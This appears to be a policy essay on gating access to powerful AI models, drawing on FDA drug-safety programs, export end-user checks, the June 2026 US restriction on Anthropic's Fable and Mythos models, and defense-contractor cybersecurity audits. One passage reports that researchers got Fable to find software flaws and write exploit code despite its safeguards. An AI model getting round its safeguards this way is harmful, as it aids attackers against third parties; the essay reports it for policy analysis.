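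The best evidence that the program did some good comes from *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019). The study tested whether prescriptions under Medicare's drug plan from 2010 to 2014 departed from their earlier trend when the program began. Prescribing immediately fell by 27%, but it began rising about a year later and nearly returned to its old level. The share of first prescriptions that went to patients without known tolerance had averaged 30%. It fell by 22.5% in relative terms, to roughly 23%, and kept falling. Fleischman and colleagues looked back as far as 90 days for signs of tolerance, which partly explains why their shares are lower than the manufacturers' figures. Something else may have changed prescribing in the same month, but overall opioid prescribing showed no such drop.

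The program probably steered the drugs away from some of the people they were most likely to kill. But it deterred prescriptions to patients with cancer, whom the drugs were meant for, about as much as prescriptions to patients without it. In the main analysis, prescriptions to both groups fell by 27%.

The recovery in prescribing coincided with the rise of the fentanyl spray Subsys. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its manufacturer used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and helped prescribers and patients through the program's requirements. Helping a customer fill in a safety form is harmless in itself, but this company made money when people met the requirements. The FDA later demanded more documentation and a patient registry, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*.

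### Seven programs out of 49

In 2013 the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, had already warned about weak evidence. It examined the FDA's reviews of 49 programs. The FDA had judged that seven programs met all their goals and 21 did not. It couldn't tell for 17 and stated no conclusion for four. Only one of the 19 programs with elements to assure safe use, which cover the riskiest drugs, met all its goals.

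These figures are better evidence about record-keeping than about injuries. Many of the goals concerned awareness, and the FDA's most common complaint was that patients did not understand the risks. A hospital may still protect patients from risks they don't understand. But the manufacturers left requested information out of 23 of the 49 reports, and the FDA had no power to penalize them for it. Ten reports also arrived late, and the FDA did not penalize this, although it could have.

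The law required the FDA to evaluate the safe-use elements of at least one drug a year, but between 2008 and the end of 2011 it completed only one evaluation. Of the 22 deficiencies its reviewers noted in earlier reports, 19 appeared again in the next ones. The Inspector General made seven recommendations and closed the last of them, on enforcement and timely reviews, in March 2025, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*.

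The programs take up staff time even when nobody knows whether they work. In the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Testimony at FDA Meeting on Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, a former hospital pharmacist described having to check more than 300 orders in an eight-hour shift, or about one every minute and a half. Some orders for REMS drugs took an hour or more. The pharmacist thought busy staff might not always have followed the requirements.

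### Locked out of iPLEDGE

Isotretinoin clears severe acne but causes severe birth defects. Since 2006, everyone who prescribes, sells or takes it in the United States has had to register with a program called iPLEDGE. Every month, for patients who can become pregnant, the doctor must confirm a negative pregnancy test and either two forms of contraception or abstinence. The patient must then confirm the contraception too, and both steps have to fall within the same seven days, as *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* explains. The pharmacy may dispense the next month's supply only after both steps are complete.

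On December 13, 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new website, which crashed repeatedly and locked out doctors and patients. The site still was not running smoothly more than a month later, The Hospitalist (2022) reported. In a Dermatology Times survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents were still locked out (*Nearly Two-Thirds Still Locked Out of iPLEDGE*, 2022), though readers who were locked out had more reason to answer. A one-week outage could use up a patient's entire window for filling a prescription. Patients who had followed every rule could not get their medicine because the website where they had to prove it was down.

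The FDA had approved the change, but the manufacturers ran the system. According to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, the FDA was ready to relax some requirements temporarily if the manufacturers' group proposed a workable solution that kept patients safe. An AI developer that checks every customer through one portal needs its own fallback, particularly if hospitals use the model to respond to attacks in progress.

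The benefit that iPLEDGE added is doubtful. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites more than 4,600 reported pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The annual rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year and was 0.3 to 0.5% afterwards. The same paper cites data suggesting that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure compared with the looser program before it. *Administrative Burden of iPLEDGE* (2022) cites studies showing that isotretinoin prescriptions fell by 29% over iPLEDGE's first two years. This evidence suggests that the extra proof iPLEDGE required achieved little. It does not show that doctors could safely do without any program, since both programs told patients to avoid pregnancy and tested for it.

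### Clozapine keeps its blood tests

The FDA came to a similar view of clozapine, a drug for people with schizophrenia whom other medicines have not helped. Clozapine can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection, so patients need regular blood tests. Under a REMS approved in 2015, prescribers had to report the results before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. The launch went so badly that the FDA extended the certification deadlines within two months. By 2023, according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, the agency was choosing not to enforce parts of the program and had begun to re-examine all of it.

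This time the FDA gathered evidence first. It studied how often doctors tested their patients and how often white cell counts fell dangerously low, working with a Boston hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs and using its own Sentinel monitoring system. Together the studies covered 20 years of data. *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reported that FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 against key parts of the program in November 2024. In February 2025 the FDA told prescribers, pharmacies and patients that they no longer had to take part, and in June it formally ended the program.

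The FDA (2025) found that the danger from clozapine was greatest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero, and it still recommends the blood tests. It stopped requiring proof of them because prescribers understood the risk much more widely than in 1989, when clozapine came on the market, and because patients and caregivers had told the advisers that the program sometimes kept people from getting the drug. Dropping the requirement is reasonable where most people would do the right thing anyway, but that isn't always the case, as Hospital B's shared login illustrates.

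### Safety rules as a weapon against competitors

A company that restricts access to its product for safety reasons can also use that control against competitors. To sell a generic drug, a company must show that its version acts in the body like the original. This usually requires testing samples of the original, which the company can normally buy from a wholesaler. But if the brand-name manufacturer restricts distribution, it can cite the safety program as a reason not to sell samples and so delay competition.

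Some manufacturers set up restricted distribution without an FDA order, for drugs that had no REMS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) and Generic Drugs*. The Congressional Research Service also cited a 2014 study, sponsored by the generic-drug industry, which estimated that such tactics cost the United States $5.4 billion a year.

Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a company sue for the samples it needs. If the drug has a REMS with safe-use elements, the company must first get an authorization from the FDA. Once the FDA has accepted the company's precautions, the manufacturer can no longer give safety as its reason for refusing. *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*, an article in Citeline's Pink Sheet, reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorizations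 and denied two by the time of publication. It also reports that the first lawsuit under the act, by the generic manufacturer Teva against Amicus Therapeutics, ended when Amicus agreed to supply the drug.

An AI developer could misuse an access gate in the same way, by refusing a rival security company, or an evaluator who has published embarrassing results, on the grounds of poor key management. The applicant would have trouble disproving this if the developer both set the standard and judged who met it. The drug industry's experience suggests that even when the criteria are written in good faith, a refused applicant needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the developer.

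### No tocilizumab for an AI model

The FDA can impose or end a REMS over the manufacturer's objections. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write their own conditions for access and can change them at will. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but based on nationality, not on how customers ran their organizations. No statute requires either company to show, as the FDA must, that each condition addresses a specific risk and does not unduly burden users.

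Conditions on access to AI would be hard to tailor to a specific risk. CAR-T's makers knew which reaction to expect, roughly when it would come and which drug would treat it, so the FDA could require hospitals to stock that drug. An AI model might help a thief, delete a hospital's records or attack a stranger's server, and no single precaution covers all three. Some conditions can still be as concrete as stocking a drug, such as Anthropic's rule that outside testers verify before each evaluation that their machines are off the internet. A certificate of general security training is less concrete and closer to the fentanyl program.

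Harm from drugs is also easier to count. A hospital knows how many patients it treated and how many developed cytokine release syndrome, so it can calculate a rate. Even so, the FDA often couldn't tell whether its programs worked. An AI developer would have more trouble still, because the victims of a stolen login may be at another company and may never learn which model the attacker used. But a developer that logs its traffic can compare a customer's attestation with the customer's actual use the next day, whereas the fentanyl regulators had to wait years for the claims data that contradicted the surveys. The developer can't do this for customers whose traffic it has agreed not to store.

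The timescale of the CAR-T program is the hardest part of the precedent to apply to AI. Hospitals had eight years, from 2017 to 2025, to get used to one kind of treatment before the FDA decided that they no longer needed certification. If open-weight models continue to match restricted ones within six or seven months, a developer will have less than a tenth of that time to learn whether its access conditions work.

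## What have export checks on end users achieved, and how have they been applied to AI?

Surgical credentialing and drug-safety programs guard mainly against accidents, while export control deals with buyers who lie about their intentions and honest buyers whose goods end up with someone else. Export control is therefore a better test of whether access restrictions can keep a dangerous tool from people who would be refused if they asked openly. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of dual-use goods, including advanced computer chips. Much of its work is end-user checks, in which a government investigates who will receive an exported item and what they will do with it.

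### How officials judge a buyer

As a first check, the buyer of a sensitive item may have to sign an end-user statement, naming the final user and the purpose and promising that the item will not be passed on to anyone else. The statement is only an attestation, and a smuggler can sign one as easily as a legitimate buyer can.

The exporter also checks whether the buyer is on government lists. Companies on the Entity List need a license to receive controlled goods, and how easily they get one depends on who is in office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for listed companies, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei. The Trump administration granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The Unverified List names foreign parties that officials tried but failed to confirm as genuine.

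Officials can also visit the buyer before deciding on the license, which is called a pre-license check. In a post-shipment verification, they visit afterwards to see whether the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said. They rate the result favorable if the buyer is complying, unfavorable if something is wrong, and "unverified" if they could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had disappeared.

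In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but only 54 were done before shipment. It processed about 30,500 license applications in the calendar year, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 applications. Nearly all its decisions to approve a buyer therefore depend on documents and intelligence.

The Bureau has few officers to make the visits. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of that year's checks, which works out to about 135 each, or more than one every two working days. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the Bureau's head, Kessler (2026), asked Congress in July 2026 to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65 because resources were "spread too thin".

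### What the auditors found

The Bureau of Industry and Security selects few exports for verification. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), it selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one in 14,600.

That fraction overstates the gap. In its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, the Bureau pointed out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, pose no threat. It also had only 11 officers at the time.

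The Bureau's handling of the shipments it did select is more worrying. Of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in its system, and 23 of those had never taken place. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although staff are supposed to submit favorable results for approval within ten days and bad ones within five. In 13 cases, staff had not put parties with bad results on an internal watch list, so those parties could have applied for another license without extra scrutiny. The Bureau's managers learned of all this from the auditors, because their software could not flag overdue checks.

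The records for Russia and Belarus were no better. The auditors examined 157 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, including every one with a bad result. For 111 of them, the central file lacked shipping records or other evidence. For seven, staff could not find any documents. One company ignored the request for a visit and turned out to have no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

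The Bureau defended its checks as effective because almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had unfavorable results. The figure does show that visits find problems that paperwork misses. But 94 of the 132 unfavorable results were "unverified", meaning that the officer had failed to establish what happened to the goods. Staff also choose shipments that look suspicious, so the 20% reflects their choices as much as the behavior of buyers in general. In the State Department's parallel program for military goods, Blue Lantern, somewhat under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Nearly all of the Bureau's visits take place after shipment, so when an officer finds that goods are missing, it is usually too late to prevent the loss.

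Nobody can tell how much diversion the checks deter. The auditors concluded that the Bureau had "no real ability to measure" what the checks contribute to compliance. The FDA had much the same problem with its drug-safety programs. The Bureau prefers to cite penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A single settlement with Cadence, a chip-design software company, accounts for $95 million of the 2025 total. Penalties reflect only the violations that officials caught, so the total could rise because enforcement improved or because smuggling increased.

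The auditors wanted the Bureau to estimate how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. The Bureau refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush their visits. That worry is reasonable, and Humphrey had a similar one about using process data to judge people. But as the auditors replied, the Bureau already sets yearly targets for checks. Without an estimate of how many it needs, it can't know whether 1,840 checks are enough.

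The Bureau would struggle to pass a check of its own operational maturity. Staff missed deadlines by years, and most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use its targeting guidelines. A 2020 audit had already found specialists using different methods and leaving checks open for years. The Bureau promised written procedures, but the guides it produced mostly explained how to enter data. A developer that plans to inspect its customers would need to be well run itself and to act on what it finds.

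A maturity requirement for AI access would also need inspectors with no stake in the result. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that staff from an agency that promotes American trade had carried out some of the Bureau's checks on firearms exports, without guidance on keeping the two duties separate.

One alleged scheme shows why an end-user statement is weak evidence on its own. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the official buyers existed to sign for someone else, and someone at Super Micro was helping them. A visit to the supposed data centers would have been much harder to fake than a signed statement.

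### A standing license for companies that prove themselves

Licensing every shipment is slow for honest buyers too. The average application took 62 days in 2025. Under the Validated End User program, a foreign company shows US officials once that it can be trusted with certain goods, and exporters can then supply it without a new license each time.

The program originally covered companies in China and India. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy consider an applicant's record of following export rules, its ability to meet the program's conditions and its ties to other companies. The applicant must also agree to let US officials inspect its sites. Approval therefore depends partly on how the applicant operates, and approved companies have less paperwork.

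In October 2024, the Bureau extended the program to data centers that wanted advanced AI chips. According to the Federal Register (2024), an applicant has to describe, among other things:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids naming them
- who can enter the building and who can log in to its systems
- how it logs and monitors activity
- its plans for vetting staff and for investigating and reporting incidents
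- how it manages the identities of its tenants, if it rents out computing power
- how much computing power each kind of use requires.

A successful applicant reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security twice a year and accepts conditions matched to the risk, such as barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List. Its government may also have to give assurances, so a well-run data center could be turned down because of its country. The Bureau planned to publish the name and location of each approved center.

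This test is more thorough than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because the applicant has to submit its plans and allow inspections. The plans only describe procedures, so it would take an inspection to find out whether a data center follows them. With a dozen or so officers for the whole world, the Bureau could not have made many inspections.

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. The rule revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced closed models.

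The rule split the standing license for data centers into universal and national licenses. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a Census Bureau notice, companies from most countries not under a US arms embargo could apply for the national license, subject to an intensive review by several agencies.

The rule's security conditions were unusually specific. Coalfire, which sells security assessments, explains that data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The rule also named specific controls from the catalog that FedRAMP uses. One of them, PS-7, requires suppliers to report when any of their staff who hold the organization's credentials leave or change jobs. Hospital B needed such a report when one of its contractors left in the spring.

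The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it. The administration thought the rule's burdens would have stifled the AI industry and alienated allies. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked whether the press release was itself a rule that the Bureau should have submitted to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law firm Miller & Chevalier was still calling the rescission "informal" in mid-2026.

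The most detailed process conditions any government had attached to AI hardware were therefore never properly tested, so nobody knows whether data centers with a yearly FedRAMP assessment would have lost track of fewer chips than others.

Companies can lose a standing license for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In September 2025, the Bureau revoked the Validated End User status that had let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China receive equipment without individual licenses. It described this as closing a loophole, not as punishing poor compliance. An organization that spends heavily to qualify for AI access will want to know how long that access will last.

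By the end of June 2026, the rules on advanced chips were a patchwork. The basic license requirements dated from 2022 and 2023 and did not depend on the AI Diffusion rule. In 2025 the Bureau restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had been free to export, and negotiated security conditions for chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then paused it. New guidance addressed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, objected that the guidance did not require chip producers to check whether their orders were reaching such subsidiaries. Miller & Chevalier expected more changes by the end of September.

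### Eighteen days in June 2026

Before June 2026, the government had used export controls mostly on the machines that run AI. That month, it applied them to people using a model over the internet.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, the limited version, to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

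On June 12, ten days after an executive order set up voluntary government previews of advanced models, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting two of its models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the company needed an individual license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, or it would face civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered "deemed exports", which means sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Lutnick gave no reason but cited powers over civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

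Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the need for the order, arguing that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model in such wide use, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later ran tests and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

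More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI, the government's testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

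On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Everyone else still needed a license. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Mythos and Fable on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which other partners, in the US and abroad, would get Mythos.

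Fable's users lost 18 days to the episode, about a tenth of the six or seven months that open-weight models take to catch up.

### What did the government judge?

On its face, the June 12 order used nationality as its test, but this was a poor response to the weakness in Fable's safeguards that prompted it. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and Hospital A's Canadian engineer was no more dangerous after Amazon's report than before. Nationality would matter more if the main fear was a foreign intelligence service, as the powers that Lutnick cited suggest. Even then, a capable service would probably use an American's login. The order most likely relied on nationality because export law was the quickest tool available, and its restrictions depend on whether the recipient is foreign.

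By June 26, access depended on a person's employer rather than on the person. The Canadian engineer could now use Mythos if the annex listed the hospital. This looks more like a judgment about organizations, and Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. But he may have meant Anthropic's safeguards, since in the same letter he praised the company's progress in its talks with the government.

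The government did not publish its criteria. "No one knows how these companies are picked," complained John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, in The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Anthropic described those admitted by their line of work, as organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Officials are also unlikely to have carried out a fresh examination of the processes of more than 100 organizations in two weeks.

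The government may have relied on Anthropic's judgment. Many of the approved companies were already in Project Glasswing, according to Hiru News, and Anthropic had applied security criteria when it expanded that program. But Glasswing also had members in other countries, and every organization cleared on June 26 was American, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. So the government was still judging nationality at this stage, but it now looked at the company's nationality instead of its staff's.

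Semafor reported that US officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern resembles those behind ordinary end-user checks, in which officials use such ties to judge where a product might go next, even when the partner's security is excellent.

Anthropic was the only organization whose processes clearly mattered. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if it fell short, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). These conditions cover the developer's continuing conduct and do not address how customers manage their logins.

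### A chip in a rack and a login

An officer who visits a data center can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the export papers. If 1,000 chips should be there and the officer finds only 600, something has gone wrong. An officer visiting a hospital that uses Mythos has nothing comparable to count, because five people can share a login without anything physical going missing.

But an export officer who counts chips learns little about how they are used. A customer can rent them from another continent, and inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal who is using it. The 2024 rule therefore called for data centers to provide customer lists and explain how they manage tenants' identities. Once export officials began to worry about who was using a chip, as well as who owned it, they needed the same evidence that an AI developer needs from its customers.

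A developer that hosts its own model can screen every request, whereas the Bureau visits a tiny fraction of shipments, usually months late. The developer can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did when it cut off all its users in an evening, but the government cannot switch off a server that has reached the wrong country. Model weights are as easy to share unnoticed as a login and as hard to take back as a chip.

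Hosting did not help Anthropic obey the June order selectively, because it could see accounts but not the nationalities of the people using them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on AI users' nationality. When a whole company shares an account, only the customer can apply such controls, and only if it knows who is using the account. Hospital A could have blocked its Canadian engineer the same evening and proved it with the log, while Hospital B could have promised to do the same but had no way of doing it.

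## Can an audit tell whether an organization will handle a model safely?

Checking a promise like Hospital B's takes both sides time and money, and is worthwhile only if an auditor's findings in March help predict how the hospital will treat a model in September. The case for testing operational maturity depends on that premise more than on any other. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has spent years trying to build a system based on the same premise.

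### Contractors who graded themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the department, and many keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), contractors holding the more sensitive kind, called controlled unclassified information, have since 2016 had to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For years the department mostly took the contractors' word that they met them.

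The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) tested that arrangement. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen had no current contract, no protected information, or none on their own systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies, including missing multi-factor authentication, weak passwords and unrepaired vulnerabilities. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole industry. The auditors also found that the contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved protected information.

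A contractor's self-assessment can be far off. Contractors start with 110 points and lose one, three or five for each requirement they miss, so the lowest possible score is −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company working for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was actually −142. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Of the $4.6 million settlement, $851,000 went to a whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf.

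The consultant found the problem, but only the company learned the result, and it had strong reasons to keep quiet. The finding therefore protected nobody for almost a year. An audit can support a decision about access only if the auditor reports to whoever makes that decision.

### Three levels and too few assessors

The department responded to the failures of self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified after contractors complained. It created almost no new security duties. Its purpose was to make contractors prove that they were already meeting the old ones, at one of three levels:

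- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and all 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves every three years. Those with defense-related information need an assessment by an accredited private organization, also every three years.
- Level 3 covers the most critical of this information and adds 24 requirements aimed at skilled, persistent attackers. The department's own assessors do the work every three years.

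At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, the department would have had someone inspect the actual controls before admitting many of its applicants. "Maturity" is a slightly misleading name, though, because the levels depend on how sensitive the information is, so a company at Level 1 isn't necessarily worse run than one at Level 3.

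The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. The second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessments a condition of winning many Level 2 contracts. On July 13, 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the department was suspending the second phase because of "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens".

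The department had estimated that a single assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports a newer estimate that small and medium-sized businesses would spend more than $7 billion a year to gain approval. There was also a shortage of assessors. More than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment, and GAO counted only 92 authorized assessment organizations in December 2025. Each would have had to assess more than 1,000 companies every three years, or about one a day. GAO had warned in March that the department's only documented plan for such a shortage was to issue waivers, which could defeat the program's purpose if it issued many.

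The department kept self-assessments and some government-led ones. On September 3 it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations, MeriTalk reported. By then it had received over 1,100 responses to its review, more than half of them in favor of the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were largely those who would have had to pay. In late October, the task force running the review outlined short- and medium-term steps to repair the program (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)).

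The most direct precedent for the proposal stalled before anyone could learn whether it worked. Some contractors had already paid for outside assessments, but we could learn little about the assessments' effect by comparing these contractors with the rest, because companies that volunteer early for an inspection are probably already better run.

There is weak evidence that the approaching deadline had an effect. In annual surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, contractors' average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to 51 in 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Over the last two of those years, the share who were highly confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 65%. Perhaps contractors had started checking their own work because they expected an outsider to check it. But the 302 who answered in 2026 may differ from earlier respondents, and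 only 63% said they had adopted multi-factor authentication, which is one of the 110 requirements.

### What inspections change

An audit can reduce harm by helping the developer turn away applicants that would have mishandled the model. It can also lead applicants to improve, because people fix problems when they expect an inspection. The best experiments on inspection study this second effect.

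California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected companies with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected companies relative to the others. The study found no sign that inspection hurt employment, sales or the companies' survival.

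Random selection makes this much better evidence than anything from surgery, drug safety or export control. Inspections reduced injuries, not just gaps in paperwork. But the inspectors could fine companies and order them to fix hazards, and they examined those hazards directly, such as unguarded machines. The study also doesn't show that companies with clean inspections went on to have fewer injuries than companies with bad ones, which is the harder part of the question for an access gate.

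Evidence from hospital accreditation comes closer to answering this question. To be paid by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, American hospitals must pass either a private accreditor's review or a state inspection. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by states, using records of more than 4 million patients aged 65 and over.

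| Result within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, 6 surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. A patient choosing between two hospitals would have learned almost nothing from the accreditor's certificate. However, the state-inspected hospitals had also passed an inspection. Like the trial of robotic surgery courses, the study compared two versions of the same thing, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with hospitals that nobody inspects.

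### What predicts a breach

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tested whether security incidents could be predicted without auditors, using 258 features of organizations' networks measured from the outside. Some features were signs of poor management, such as misconfigured servers, and others were signs of existing trouble, such as spam sent from the organization's own machines. They trained a statistical model on these features and tested it against reports of more than 1,000 security incidents in 2013 and 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not.

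This is the best evidence I know of that badly run organizations show signs of it before an incident. But it covers only incidents that became public, and the features don't measure staff vetting or what happens when an AI agent misbehaves. Attackers have also changed a lot since 2014.

Insurers also want to predict security incidents. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that hardened their systems (set up servers and software securely from the start) were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Clients that used multi-factor authentication broadly were only 1.4 times less likely. Anthropic requires broad use of multi-factor authentication at every tier but does not ask about hardening.

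The broker's figures don't establish that hardening prevents breaches, because a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. This matters less to a developer choosing among applicants than to a security manager deciding what to buy. The developer can use any reliable sign of a well-run company, whether or not it is what keeps the company safe. But once applicants learn which sign counts, a company can harden only the three servers that an auditor will see, and the sign is then no longer reliable.

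No comparable study of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports seems to exist, although these are the documents AI developers accept. Until there is one, a developer that accepts them is relying on the documents' reputation.

### One thousand applicants

Even an audit that predicts well will turn away many good applicants if bad ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply for a restricted model and 20 of them would mishandle it. An audit that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly fails 10% of the other 980 would reject 16 bad applicants and 98 good ones. These figures are invented, but the audit's accuracy is not far from what Liu and colleagues achieved with network data.

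The audit rejects 114 organizations, of which 16 would have mishandled the model and 98 would not. It admits 886, of which four will mishandle it. The share of mishandlers among organizations with access falls from 2% to about 0.45%. This is a large improvement for people outside those organizations, but 86% of the rejected applicants would have done nothing wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

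| Would mishandle the model | Audit catches | Audit wrongly fails | Rejected | Rejected who deserved it | Mishandlers among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 10% | 114 | 16 | 0.45% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 108 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 200 | 80% | 10% | 240 | 160 | 5.3% |

The audit in the third row is no better than choosing at random. It still rejects 100 organizations, so from outside it looks about as strict as the good audit in the first row. The number of refusals is therefore no evidence that an audit works. In the last row, where mishandling is common, two-thirds of the refusals are deserved, so an audit is easier to defend when many applicants are badly run.

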